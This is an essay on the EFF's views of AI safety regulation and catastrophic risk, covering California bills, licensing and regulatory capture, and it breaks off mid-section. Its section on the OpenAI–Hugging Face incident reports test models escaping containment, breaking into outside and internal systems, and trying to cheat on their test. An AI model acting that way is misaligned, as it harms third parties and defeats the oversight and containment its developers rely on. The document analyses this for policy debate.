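# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's Deeplinks Blog on AI Safety Regulation and Existential Risk

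## What EFF is and how it judges proposed AI laws

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US nonprofit, founded in 1990, that defends civil liberties in digital technology, especially privacy and free expression. EFF describes its work as litigation, policy analysis, grassroots activism and software development. Since 2023 it has commented on many proposed AI laws on its blog, Deeplinks. It has repeatedly argued that lawmakers should act against harms already evident in specific uses of AI, and should distrust rules justified mainly by the prospect of a future disaster.

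That puts EFF at odds with much of the AI safety community, the researchers, institutes and campaigners whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. They disagree among themselves about policy. Their central worry is catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or comparable damage. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Many of the laws in dispute apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Guariglia (2026), a senior policy analyst at EFF, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that a model at the frontier today will probably fall behind it within a couple of months.

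### Who pays for EFF, and what it publishes

EFF often warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to protect themselves from competitors. Readers may fairly ask who funds EFF itself. Guariglia told the subcommittee that its money comes primarily from more than 30,000 dues-paying members, that donations under $10,000 make up more than 80% of that funding, and that corporate sponsors supply less than 5% of the total.

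EFF's *Annual Report 2024* supports the corporate figure, but it also shows that small donors, who make up most of the membership, did not provide most of the income in the 2023–24 fiscal year. Income that year was $33.2 million. Corporate contributions came to $894,100, under 3%, and most of that was money that companies' employees or customers had directed to EFF. The largest single item was bequests, at $11.7 million, about twice the total of all individual gifts under $10,000. Courts sent EFF another $6.1 million in leftover class-action money, nearly all of it from one case against the bank Wells Fargo. None of the four companies that EFF thanks by name (Fastly, DuckDuckGo, Corellium and No Starch Press) is a frontier AI developer.

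EFF's publications differ in weight. Staff sign their Deeplinks posts but usually write as "we", for the organisation. The blog also mixes genres. *Help EFF Cut the AI Hype* (Jue, 2026), for example, is a membership appeal. A letter to a legislature is more formal, because it commits EFF to a position on the text of one bill. When California's A.B. 412, a bill on disclosing copyrighted works in training data, came back in 2026, EFF sent a letter of opposition to a state Senate committee. Mullin (2026) argued against the bill for a general audience in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, which the technology site Techdirt reprinted.

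Testimony goes into the record of a hearing, where legislators can question the witness. Guariglia's appearance produced a footnoted written statement, a short speech and a Deeplinks summary, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026). The written statement is the fullest of the three. A friend-of-the-court brief is narrower than testimony because it argues points of law in a live case, where opposing lawyers can answer it. EFF filed 46 of these briefs in 2025 (*2025 Annual Report*). The formal documents also draw on the blog, and Guariglia cites several Deeplinks posts in his footnotes. A signed post is good evidence of what EFF thinks, but a letter or testimony is better evidence of what it will ask a legislature to do.

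### Seven questions for a bill

EFF set out its method for judging proposed AI laws in *Generative AI Policy Must Be Precise, Careful, and Practical*, published in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's public release. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content on request. The post lists seven questions for policymakers to ask about any proposal.

EFF first asks whether a proposed law is necessary and properly focused. It regards generative AI as a general-purpose tool with many harmless uses, so a rule aimed at the tool burdens those uses along with the bad ones. The alternative is use-based regulation, which focuses on what a person or organization does with AI rather than on building or publishing the model. Sometimes lawmakers need no new law. To address misinformation, EFF would have them first check whether anyone has the resources to enforce existing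 fraud and defamation law, which courts have spent decades balancing against free expression.

Two of the questions concern evidence. Has anyone documented the harm, or is it still speculative? Does the proposal focus on speculative harms at the expense of well-documented ones? EFF's examples of documented harms are predictive policing, government use of facial recognition, and biased decisions in housing, hiring and public benefits. EFF sets a high bar, since its example of an unproven harm is social media's effect on mental health, which researchers had studied extensively by 2023 without settling the question. The AI safety community's most obvious objection to this standard is that nobody can document a catastrophe in advance.

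EFF also asks who would gain from a proposed law. Developer licensing requires a company to get government permission to train or release a model, while registration requires only notice. In the post, EFF objects to licensing because large firms can easily carry the burden, but it could be prohibitive for independent open-source developers. When big companies ask for regulation, EFF wants lawmakers to check whether the rules would cement those companies' power.

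A rule must also be flexible enough to outlast the current technology, and it must reduce the harm. EFF applies the second requirement to watermarks, which show that an image came from an AI system. The image generator DALL-E put a few coloured squares in the corner of each picture. The squares help honest people who share the picture, but a fraudster can crop them out. EFF writes that marks embedded deeper in the image have almost always failed against people determined to remove them.

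Last, EFF asks what else the law would damage. Its main concern is open-source AI, which in practice often means open weights, where a developer publishes a model's learned parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. EFF argues that controls on publishing models this way may violate the First Amendment because US courts treat code as speech, a principle EFF itself litigated in the 1990s over encryption. It also raises copyright licensing here, meaning payment to rights holders for the use of their works in training. EFF uses the word "licensing" both for this and for the separate idea of licensing developers. When it attacked "AI licensing schemes" in its 2025 comments on the federal AI Action Plan, it meant copyright payments.

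EFF does not rank the seven questions or say how many a bill may fail. The questions work as a checklist, and a bill's result depends largely on how strictly one reads "documented".

EFF's *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a two-page paper for Congress from the same month, answers these questions. Its main heading is "Regulate Uses, Not the Technology". EFF supports rules for automated decisions in employment, housing and criminal justice. It opposes limits on computing power, which it calls nearly impossible to enforce. It also opposes an AI commission with licensing power, which it expects would leave AI development to the largest companies. In one sentence, the paper denies that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe.

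The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, has a different starting point from EFF but sorts public worries about AI in much the same way. Its *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) concludes that only a few of these worries require AI-specific regulation. An academic paper, *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), offers more qualified support. It recommends that regulation target use cases and impact instead of technical specifications, which is close to EFF's rule. But it also finds that the training, outputs and supply chain of generative AI depart from the assumptions behind existing regulations. If that is right, looking to existing law first, as EFF advises, will work less often for generative AI than it did for older technologies.

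### A given use, by a given entity, in a specific context

In February 2026, EFF restated the method in *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits* (Noble, Trendacosta and Walsh, 2026), which tells regulators to focus on the effects of "a given use or tool, by a given entity, in a specific context". Its examples show why the entity matters. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research nonprofit, used language models to go through millions of pages of police misconduct records. A police force could use the same ability to monitor the public, and EFF would call that mass surveillance. The software is similar in both cases, but the two uses differ in who holds the power and who is harmed by a mistake.

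Of the harms they discuss, Noble and colleagues give the most space to automated decisions about people. They argue that AI should never be part of a decision to arrest or deport someone, to place a person in foster care, or to deny important benefits or medical care. A model trained on past arrests, they reason, will reproduce the discrimination in those arrests, and a human reviewer will not reliably correct it, because reviewers tend to defer to the machine or use its output as a pretext for their own prejudice. The errors are also hard to see. In one of their examples, an image classifier took a ruler in the picture as a sign of a malignant tumour. They conclude that the higher the stakes, the less anyone should use the technology.

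EFF's other constant concern is surveillance. Guariglia told Congress that privacy used to depend partly on the high cost of following people, and that AI removes that cost. A model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their website visits, social media activity and phone's location during services.

The February post's account of harms does not include mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control, though the post grants that thinking ahead about potential misuse helps to spot risks. The post also opposes complete preemption of state AI regulation. Preemption means a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

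EFF proposes different remedies for different harms. It demands that government systems that support important decisions be interpretable, explainable and auditable. To limit surveillance, Guariglia asked Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. On its current AI page, EFF turns first to existing tools, such as privacy lawsuits and transparency measures, and calls for new protections only where those fall short. EFF is still willing to support laws that single out AI, and it backed California's S.B. 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which addresses automated decision-making at work.

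EFF faced a harder case in the autumn of 2026, after frontier systems under test had broken into outside websites, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI research. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) advised legislators to confine any new law to the "immediate, demonstrated risks" from such incidents. It argued that established security practice, such as better monitoring and stronger sandboxing (isolating a program from other systems), could have prevented or mitigated the Hugging Face breach. Because the harmful use was the developer's own testing, use-based regulation covers work inside the laboratory, and EFF accepts that it should. The episode also exposes a weakness in waiting for demonstrated harm, since somebody must first notice the harm. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) reports that developers failed to detect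 most of the breaches until long afterwards.

### A worked example: personal data in AI training

EFF often uses privacy as an example. A legislator might learn that companies train AI models on personal information and want a bill to stop it.

This harm easily satisfies the evidence questions. *Large language models and data protection* (2024), by the advocacy group Privacy International, describes indiscriminate scraping of data for training and models that "regurgitate" personal data in their answers. EFF's white paper *Privacy First* (2023) calls for immediate attention to another practice, in which companies use the private information they hold on their own customers as training data.

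Better enforcement of existing law is not enough here, because the United States has no comprehensive national privacy law. The legislator needs a new statute and has to decide what it should cover. A company that can train a model on its customers' messages can also use them to target advertising, sell them to a data broker or hand them to the police. A bill about AI training would prevent only the first of these uses. A bill about data collection and use would cover them all, along with uses that nobody has yet invented, which also makes it more flexible. It does better on market power too, because the firms with the most personal data have the most to lose. EFF also argues that data privacy laws are comparatively easy to write within the First Amendment, unlike laws that put online content behind age checks.

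These questions lead EFF to propose a general privacy law, which *Privacy First* sets out. Companies could process a person's data only with opt-in consent, and only as strictly necessary to provide what that person asked for. The law would ban advertising based on people's online behaviour. Individuals could sue over violations, and the federal law would not preempt stronger state laws. EFF now explicitly asks for such a law to cover training data for generative AI.

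The Youth AI Privacy Act, which was before a Senate committee in August 2026, is an example of the kind of AI-only bill EFF wants to avoid. It would make AI companies write separate privacy rules for children. Daly (2026) objects in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox* that the bill would require more data collection.

However, EFF's own commitments leave a large gap in its solution. In the two-page framework, EFF treats scraping publicly available data as activity the First Amendment protects. Consent rules would therefore do a lot to protect customers whose private messages a company holds, but much less for people whose details are on a public web page, even though scraping is one of the practices Privacy International complains about.

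It is also unclear whether general rules can constrain AI at all. *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, a 2024 paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), concludes that existing and proposed privacy laws are not sufficient to deal with the race for training data, because some of the harm falls on society as a whole and individual data rights alone cannot address it. EFF's limit on processing partly addresses this, since it binds companies whether or not any individual complains. Privacy International adds that AI companies struggle to honour existing data rights because of the way language models work. Europe already has the sort of general law that EFF wants for the United States, but its data protection board has still had to draft guidelines specifically on web scraping for AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US group with concerns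 close to EFF's, has filed comments telling the board to go further.

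## EFF's doubts about catastrophic risk, and the replies

A reader of Deeplinks can find three objections to talk of AI catastrophe: catastrophe is unlikely, or at least unproven; the talk distracts lawmakers from harms people already suffer; and it serves as advertising for AI companies. EFF's writing doesn't always separate these objections, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a danger that a company exaggerates for profit might still be real.

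### Unproven, or unlikely?

EFF's bluntest statement comes in its 2023 framework for Congress, where it denies that lawmakers need to regulate AI to avoid catastrophe. EFF could mean that AI will not cause a catastrophe, or that it might but regulating the technology would not help. In the seven questions it published the same month, EFF makes a weaker claim than either, that an undocumented harm is a poor basis for law. A lawmaker who accepts that claim can vote against the bill without taking a position on how likely catastrophe is.

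The best argument for this test comes from EFF's experience with national security. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told Congress that EFF has fought for decades to expose secret interpretations of surveillance law that the government used to spy on Americans unconstitutionally. When a government claims powers by citing a grave danger but keeps the evidence secret, the public cannot check whether the danger justified the powers. Asking for documented harm first is one defence against this.

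The safety community replies that some harms cannot be undone. Regulators usually learn from accidents, withdrawing a product or changing the rules after it injures people. This works because society survives the accident and can do better next time. If an AI system killed a large part of humanity or permanently took control away from humans, waiting for proof would mean acting too late. On this view, lawmakers should weigh how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could repair it. Even a fairly small chance of irreparable harm can justify some burden now.

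A weakness of this reply is that nobody can measure the chance. Without some evidence of how the harm would come about, the same reasoning would support almost any precaution against almost anything. Laws are also hard to undo. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, Klonick (2026) points to website cookie notices, which survive although people know they do little good. Unlike extinction, though, a bad law is reversible, even if repeal is slow.

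EFF does not wait for proof of harm in every field. Guariglia argued for a precautionary rule that governments must not adopt powerful new technologies without strong safeguards. He also predicted that an earlier harm would recur. The National Security Agency (NSA) had found software flaws and kept them secret for its own spying, and hostile states and criminals later found and used the same flaws. "This will happen again," he said, because AI makes it easier for several parties to discover a flaw independently. He based this prediction on a past case and a known mechanism. The safety community could meet that standard before any catastrophe occurs by showing smaller cases of AI systems escaping their developers' control and giving a reason to expect larger ones.

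### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

The complaint about distraction also underlies one of the 2023 questions, and EFF repeated the complaint in its letter on S.B. 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models. A legislature can pass only so many technology laws, and one designed to prevent a catastrophe may not cover the systems that hurt people today.

One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled in July 2026. Klonick says it would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. It covers companies with $500 million in AI revenue, for models that cost $100 million or more in computing power to train. The bill could pass without helping the people EFF worries about most, because a firm that sells tenant-screening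 software would almost certainly fall below those thresholds, and a police force that relies on a faulty face match is not an AI company.

The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, two groups that campaign on AI risk, have argued that one law can address both present and future harms. This is plausible for some duties. An independent auditor can check a system for both discriminatory errors and dangerous abilities. A liability rule can help both a tenant wrongly rejected by software and a company whose servers an AI agent broke into. But the law has to cover the systems behind both kinds of harm, and a law with the Kill Switch Act's thresholds would not.

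Attention to frontier AI also probably doesn't always come at the expense of other issues. Guariglia testified at a hearing on frontier models and critical infrastructure, and he used much of his statement to argue against government surveillance. Interest in frontier models had given EFF an audience for its oldest concern. One hearing is thin evidence, but its effect was the opposite of what the distraction argument implies.

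### Fear as advertising

EFF does not quite claim in its documents that talk of catastrophe is marketing. Jue's membership appeal describes EFF's staff as cutting through AI hype. Guariglia warned that lobbying by for-profit companies tempts the government to deploy new technology too fast. Both complaints are about companies overselling how useful AI is. EFF's 2023 advice to be suspicious when big companies ask for regulation is about market power instead.

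Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, makes the full argument. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the technology historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products, so that warning of a product's danger also advertises its power. Her examples are the open letters on extinction risk, signed by executives who were racing to build the technology, and the safety frameworks that companies announce alongside new models.

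However, many of the people who warn of catastrophic risk have no product to sell. Andrea Miotti's nonprofit ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, which someone selling AI would be unlikely to request. Others have given something up, as one Anthropic researcher did by resigning. Three US senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026, and LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the negotiations said the resignation had largely motivated it.

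None of this clears the executives Klonick has in mind, but a speaker's motive is only a reason to check a claim, which may still be true. By October 2026 EFF, which had no model to sell, was itself warning the public that frontier models had made serious software flaws much easier to find.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

A real incident in July 2026 bears on this dispute. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. By OpenAI's account, they were trying to cheat on the test. They took tens of thousands of automated actions before anyone noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, reported it to law enforcement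 and suspected a frontier laboratory. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues see this as a lapse in ordinary isolation and monitoring, citing OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Several security professionals took a similar view. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing laboratory.

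Others saw misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Miotti argued that the breach demonstrated the threat from superintelligent AI. OpenAI partly agrees that the behaviour was misaligned. Its later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, groups the incident with "other misaligned model activity". According to the paper, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The paper also confirms that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of the risk.

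These explanations are compatible, because the breach required both weak containment and models that went beyond the limits of their task. Weak containment explains how the models could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. If OpenAI had isolated the test properly and watched it closely, the models might have made the same attempt, but Hugging Face would probably have come to little or no harm. Hugging Face would also have been safe, even with containment just as weak, if the models had kept to their task.

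OpenAI had set the models a hacking exercise and lowered their safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. The models were also only trying to pass a test. The incident supports Miotti's ban only with further premises, chiefly that more capable models will also overstep their limits and that containment will not keep up with them. However, developers have to test dangerous abilities to know about them, so they will keep creating similar conditions. The incident is also roughly the kind of evidence that EFF's own way of reasoning requires, a small documented case with a mechanism that could recur on a larger scale.

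Klonick concedes that the safety community can plausibly claim vindication, since its researchers had warned for years that an autonomous agent could breach containment and attack a real third party, while enthusiasts dismissed the idea as speculative. She objects to how OpenAI told the story. In her reading, the company presented its own lapse as proof of how capable its models were, then brought the victim into its programme for trusted users of those models. She does not think OpenAI staged the breach, but she thinks it turned a crisis into a product demonstration shortly before an expected stock market listing.

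Klonick thinks the incident exposed more ordinary failings than an overpowerful machine. A company disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and harmed an outsider, with no external oversight and no clear liability. The distinction matters to her because blaming an overpowerful machine makes a kill switch look like the answer. She would instead require companies to report incidents, submit their containment and testing practices to independent audit, meet security standards for internal tests and be legally liable for harm to third parties. She adds that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to what laboratories do internally, where this breach began.

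Her criticism of the kill switch is sound, and the late discovery of the attack strengthens it, because nobody can shut down an attack they have not noticed. But she overstates the contrast with the Kill Switch Act, since the bill would also require the incident reports she wants. Her conclusion that AI companies are "ordinary firms that cut corners" also leaves out that the intruder here was the firm's own product, which had escaped, whereas poor security at an ordinary firm usually lets an outsider in.

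*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that known security practice will not remain enough. It finds that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge earlier, during development, and it calls for new technical controls. EFF and AISI could both be right, because old methods might have stopped the July breach and still fail against the models of 2027. AISI is not proposing to make its practices compulsory, so its disagreement with EFF is more about engineering than about law.

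### EFF's cybersecurity advice from June to November 2026

EFF changed both its account of the danger and its view of who should deal with it over the second half of 2026. In June, Guariglia told Congress that AI tools had "dramatically reduced the skill required to find vulnerabilities". Nearly everything he asked for was a job for government. He wanted agencies to disclose the software flaws they find, update their own systems promptly, retire old ones, and invest in programming languages that prevent certain common errors, because those errors cause at least 65% of software vulnerabilities.

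He did not treat any one model as the source of the danger. He said that five US companies were working at the frontier, that competitors worldwide were trying to match them, and that even models behind the frontier were remarkably capable. If that is right, there is little to gain from singling out one product, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the administration took out of circulation that month through export controls.

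EFF portrayed the AI companies fairly favorably in its June writing. Guariglia described them as insisting on guardrails that the military was trying to override. Two weeks later, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

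By October the tone was more alarmed. In *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse*, Quintin and McKinney (2026) wrote that finding a severe flaw used to take years of training, and that flaws able to cripple the whole internet used to turn up only every few years. They said this was no longer true, and that several had turned up in the last two weeks of October alone. A companion post the same day argued that companies that depend on open-source software should help pay for its upkeep.

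*Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), by the anoni.net community, checks the figures in that companion post. EFF counted about 400,000 publicly recorded vulnerabilities since 1988, including 13,000 new ones in October, and thought 2026 would likely account for more than a quarter of the total. The forecast is plausible, since the security firm Brandefense counted 86,533 records for 2026 by 25 October, against 48,151 in all of 2025. Even at 13,000 a month, the year would end with more than 110,000 out of roughly 425,000. But the count exaggerates the danger. Some of the growth comes from cataloguing old flaws, and the US government's list of flaws that attackers have actually used grew by only 272 in the same period, about three for every thousand new records.

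EFF's main example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on most web servers. An audit in 2024 found signs of the problem, but the maintainers could find no way to exploit it, so they gave it a low priority and left it unfixed. In August 2026, by EFF's account, researchers using the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models found the flaw again and worked out an attack. The PHP project released a fix on 21 October, but EFF reported that more than 33 million websites were still running vulnerable versions. That number may be too high, because some systems receive the fix without changing their version number.

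With limited resources, the maintainers had put documented problems ahead of a speculative one, which is roughly what EFF recommended to lawmakers in its 2023 questions. Their judgement was reasonable given what they knew, but more capable AI made it wrong. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, has blamed both the security team's decision process and its lack of resources. The case strongly supports the safety community's argument that an undemonstrated harm may still deserve attention. It also illustrates EFF's side, since a patch could fix the mistake.

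When McKinney and Python introduced EFF's cybersecurity framework for AI in November, they wrote that some of the world's largest technology companies had skipped basic precautions while testing frontier systems connected to the internet. The results included breaches of numerous outside websites, including one belonging to Australia's healthcare system. McKinney and Python blamed inadequate monitoring for the late discovery of most of these incidents.

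These positions are mostly consistent. From June onwards EFF treated AI hacking as a real danger and as a security problem with many known remedies, but it changed who it said had to act. In June it mainly called on the government. In October it added companies that rely on open-source code and ordinary users, whom it told to keep their software updated and use a password manager. In September and November it called on AI developers.

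Quintin and McKinney begin from the premise that any software in use contains a security flaw somewhere. The barriers that isolate a model during a test are also software. If AI has made flaws easy to find, those barriers become less reliable as the models they contain improve, and the confidence in stronger isolation expressed in September looks less justified. Monitoring can catch a model that has found a gap, but it helps only if somebody acts on the warning in time.

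EFF now seems to accept binding duties on AI developers, at least in principle. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues want any new legislation to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies cannot take "unreasonable risks with the public's security". This is close to the language of negligence. Such a duty would depend on how carefully a company behaves, whatever the size or ability of its model, and would fit well with Klonick's list of duties. It would also go further than a rule against documented harm, because a company that runs a reckless test has taken an unreasonable risk even if no harm results. EFF justifies the duty by pointing to breaches that have already happened. A member of the safety community would want it also to cover dangers that have so far appeared only on a small scale or in the laboratory. It is unclear how many of these would meet EFF's demand for "demonstrated risks".

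## Licensing, registration and government power over AI developers

In its 2023 framework for Congress, EFF opposed any commission with the power to license AI developers. It takes this position because it worries that large companies will end up controlling the rules and that officials will use the rules to gain power over the companies.

Regulatory capture happens mainly because audits, paperwork and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Large firms can also spare staff to help regulators write the details of the rules. Once the rules keep newcomers out, the established firms have a reason to defend them.

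A company that needs an official's permission to release a product depends on that official's goodwill. The official can then ask for things unrelated to safety, such as help with surveillance, and may never need to refuse a permit, because the company knows that a refusal is possible.

Vague rules make both problems worse because they are expensive to interpret and leave officials to decide what they mean. In its best-known intervention on frontier AI, EFF mostly complains about vagueness.

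### The letter on S.B. 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's S.B. 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models and created CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. EFF (2024) took a position of "support if amended" in a 26 March 2024 letter from Hayley Tsukayama, its associate director of legislative activism, to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The letter addressed the bill as amended that day, before legislators made considerable further changes.

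Tsukayama first questioned the bill's definitions. The bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a reportable safety incident, unless a user had requested the behaviour. It defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior", and she questioned why unsafe behaviour at a user's request should not count. The bill's list of hazardous abilities ended with a catch-all for other threats of comparable severity. She asked who would decide which threats qualified, by what measure and with whose input.

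The bill also required developers to determine that their models were safe, with criminal penalties if they were wrong. EFF thought risk assessment should be standard practice, but objected to punishing people for "failing to predict the future correctly". It found the 30-day grace period for honest mistakes too short, because problems might take longer to appear. To show how hard it is to make a model safe in itself, Tsukayama borrowed an example from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of AI hype. A phishing email reads like any other email, and the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails at all. The example works well for fraud, but less well for the mass-casualty weapons that worried the bill's supporters, since a request for help with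 a nerve agent does not look routine.

The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to collect personal information about customers and keep records for seven years in case the state's new Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General demanded them. The companies would also have needed a way to shut a model down. EFF objected that the bill didn't make clear when officials could demand the records or a shutdown, which could give the government control over models that people were using lawfully.

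Tsukayama argued that if the requirements were so vague that few people could work out how to comply, only the corporations with the most money would be able to operate.

EFF's position was "support if amended," but the change it wanted would have removed nearly all of the bill's safety rules. It asked Wiener to refocus the bill on CalCompute, because cheap public computing power would help researchers and small firms compete without giving anyone authority over models. Its support for CalCompute was conditional on California fully funding the cluster and keeping it independent of the companies it was supposed to compete with.

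### How the bill's defenders replied

By June the bill had reached the other chamber, where the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) defended it at length. The committee's proposed version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model at the time. No ordinary start-up would come close to it, and only the legislature could change the dollar figure. The committee added that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do.

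Some of EFF's other objections were also weaker by then. The bill no longer included the phrase about a "sustained sequence". The penalties the committee described were civil, at up to 10% of a model's development cost excluding labour, or 30% for a repeat violation. The requirement that developers be able to shut down a model covered only the copies they controlled, and the Attorney General could seek a shutdown order only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But the bill kept the catch-all for comparable harms and the seven-year customer records, though the records were required only for customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

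The committee insisted that this was not "a state-sponsored licensing regime", but that was only partly true of its own version. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a private outside auditor to release a covered model, and the Frontier Model Division, a state body, would have accredited the auditors.

The industry's opposition to S.B. 1047 weakens the capture argument, because it suggests that large companies didn't expect the bill to protect them. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, saying that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had already opposed it. Their opposition doesn't settle the matter, because a company can dislike a rule that hurts its rivals more, and may prefer a federal regulator for its own reasons. However, with a $100 million threshold, the bill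 would have affected few small rivals.

Supporters of federal licensing use the same tiered approach, with the strictest duties falling on a handful of systems. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has proposed a central federal authority over advanced general-purpose AI, with extra scrutiny for systems that cross any one of several thresholds, including training compute. Tiers are a good answer to the fear that compliance costs will favor large companies. They do little to address the fear of state power and may increase it, since the few companies that need the government's permission would be the ones whose cooperation it most wants.

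Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he criticised the bill for singling out the largest models and ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. That criticism is in line with EFF's views. But Newsom also said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

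### Testing the letter's objections on S.B. 53

Wiener tried again with S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. EFF's letter was about a different bill, so the results below come from applying its reasoning to S.B. 53 and are not EFF's own assessment.

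| EFF's concern in 2024 | What S.B. 53 does | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague definitions | Defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Mostly |
| Penalties for wrong predictions | Bans materially false statements about risk, but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith; caps fines at $1 million | Yes |
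| Customer-identity records | Imposes no such duty | Yes |
| Shutdown powers | Creates none | Yes |
| Compliance only the rich can afford | Applies its full duties only to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes |
| Neglect of present harms | Covers only catastrophic risk | No |
| A funded, independent CalCompute | Plans the cluster once the state provides money; allows private donations | Partly |

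S.B. 53 therefore resolves nearly every practical objection in the letter. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have to report serious incidents, but their public reports need to include little more than a release date, a list of languages and a statement of intended uses.

The remaining disagreement is about whether catastrophic risk deserves its own law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement S.B. 53, argues that the law's main job is to produce evidence, because acting early and waiting both carry risks. Companies disclose what they do about risk, and the state checks. This defence of the law ought to appeal to EFF, since a legislature that wants documented harms before it regulates needs someone to document them.

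S.B. 53 may not do that job very well. After opposition to the bill, its supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Loss of control of a model now counts only if it kills or injures someone. Under those definitions, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face breach. EFF's checklist addresses companies that shape rules to keep out competitors, but here companies seem to have used their influence to get weaker rules.

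In September 2026, Newsom revived the idea of a shutdown mechanism with an executive order on independent oversight and an AI "kill switch". In a statement that Tsukayama co-signed, EFF welcomed the order as a chance for dialogue but insisted that the most immediate concerns were harms such as biased employment decisions, not "rogue super-intelligence".

### Do compliance costs protect large companies?

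Good evidence on this is scarce. EFF's letter gives a reason to expect the effect but doesn't measure it. S.B. 53 took effect only in January 2026. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. These laws are too new to have visibly changed who competes at the frontier, and their thresholds exempt most of the firms EFF worries about.

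The political record on regulatory capture is mixed. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported S.B. 53, as the capture theory would predict. But two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. If incumbents had wanted the bill as protection from competition, they should have been more united behind it.

EFF's argument is stronger for rules without a size threshold. Mullin (2025), in *California's A.B. 412*, warned that making developers track and disclose every registered copyrighted work in their training data could crush start-ups and cement a big tech monopoly. The cost of finding those works depends largely on the size of the dataset, so a small company with a large dataset could face costs out of proportion to its income.

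EFF made a similar argument about copyright in its March 2025 comments on the federal AI Action Plan. The comments criticized "AI licensing schemes," meaning copyright licenses rather than government permits. EFF said these schemes intrude on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and act as a paywall that protects the largest technology and media companies.

### The Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic

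EFF's fear of arbitrary state power has much better evidence, nearly all of it from 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main case. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of its model, Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

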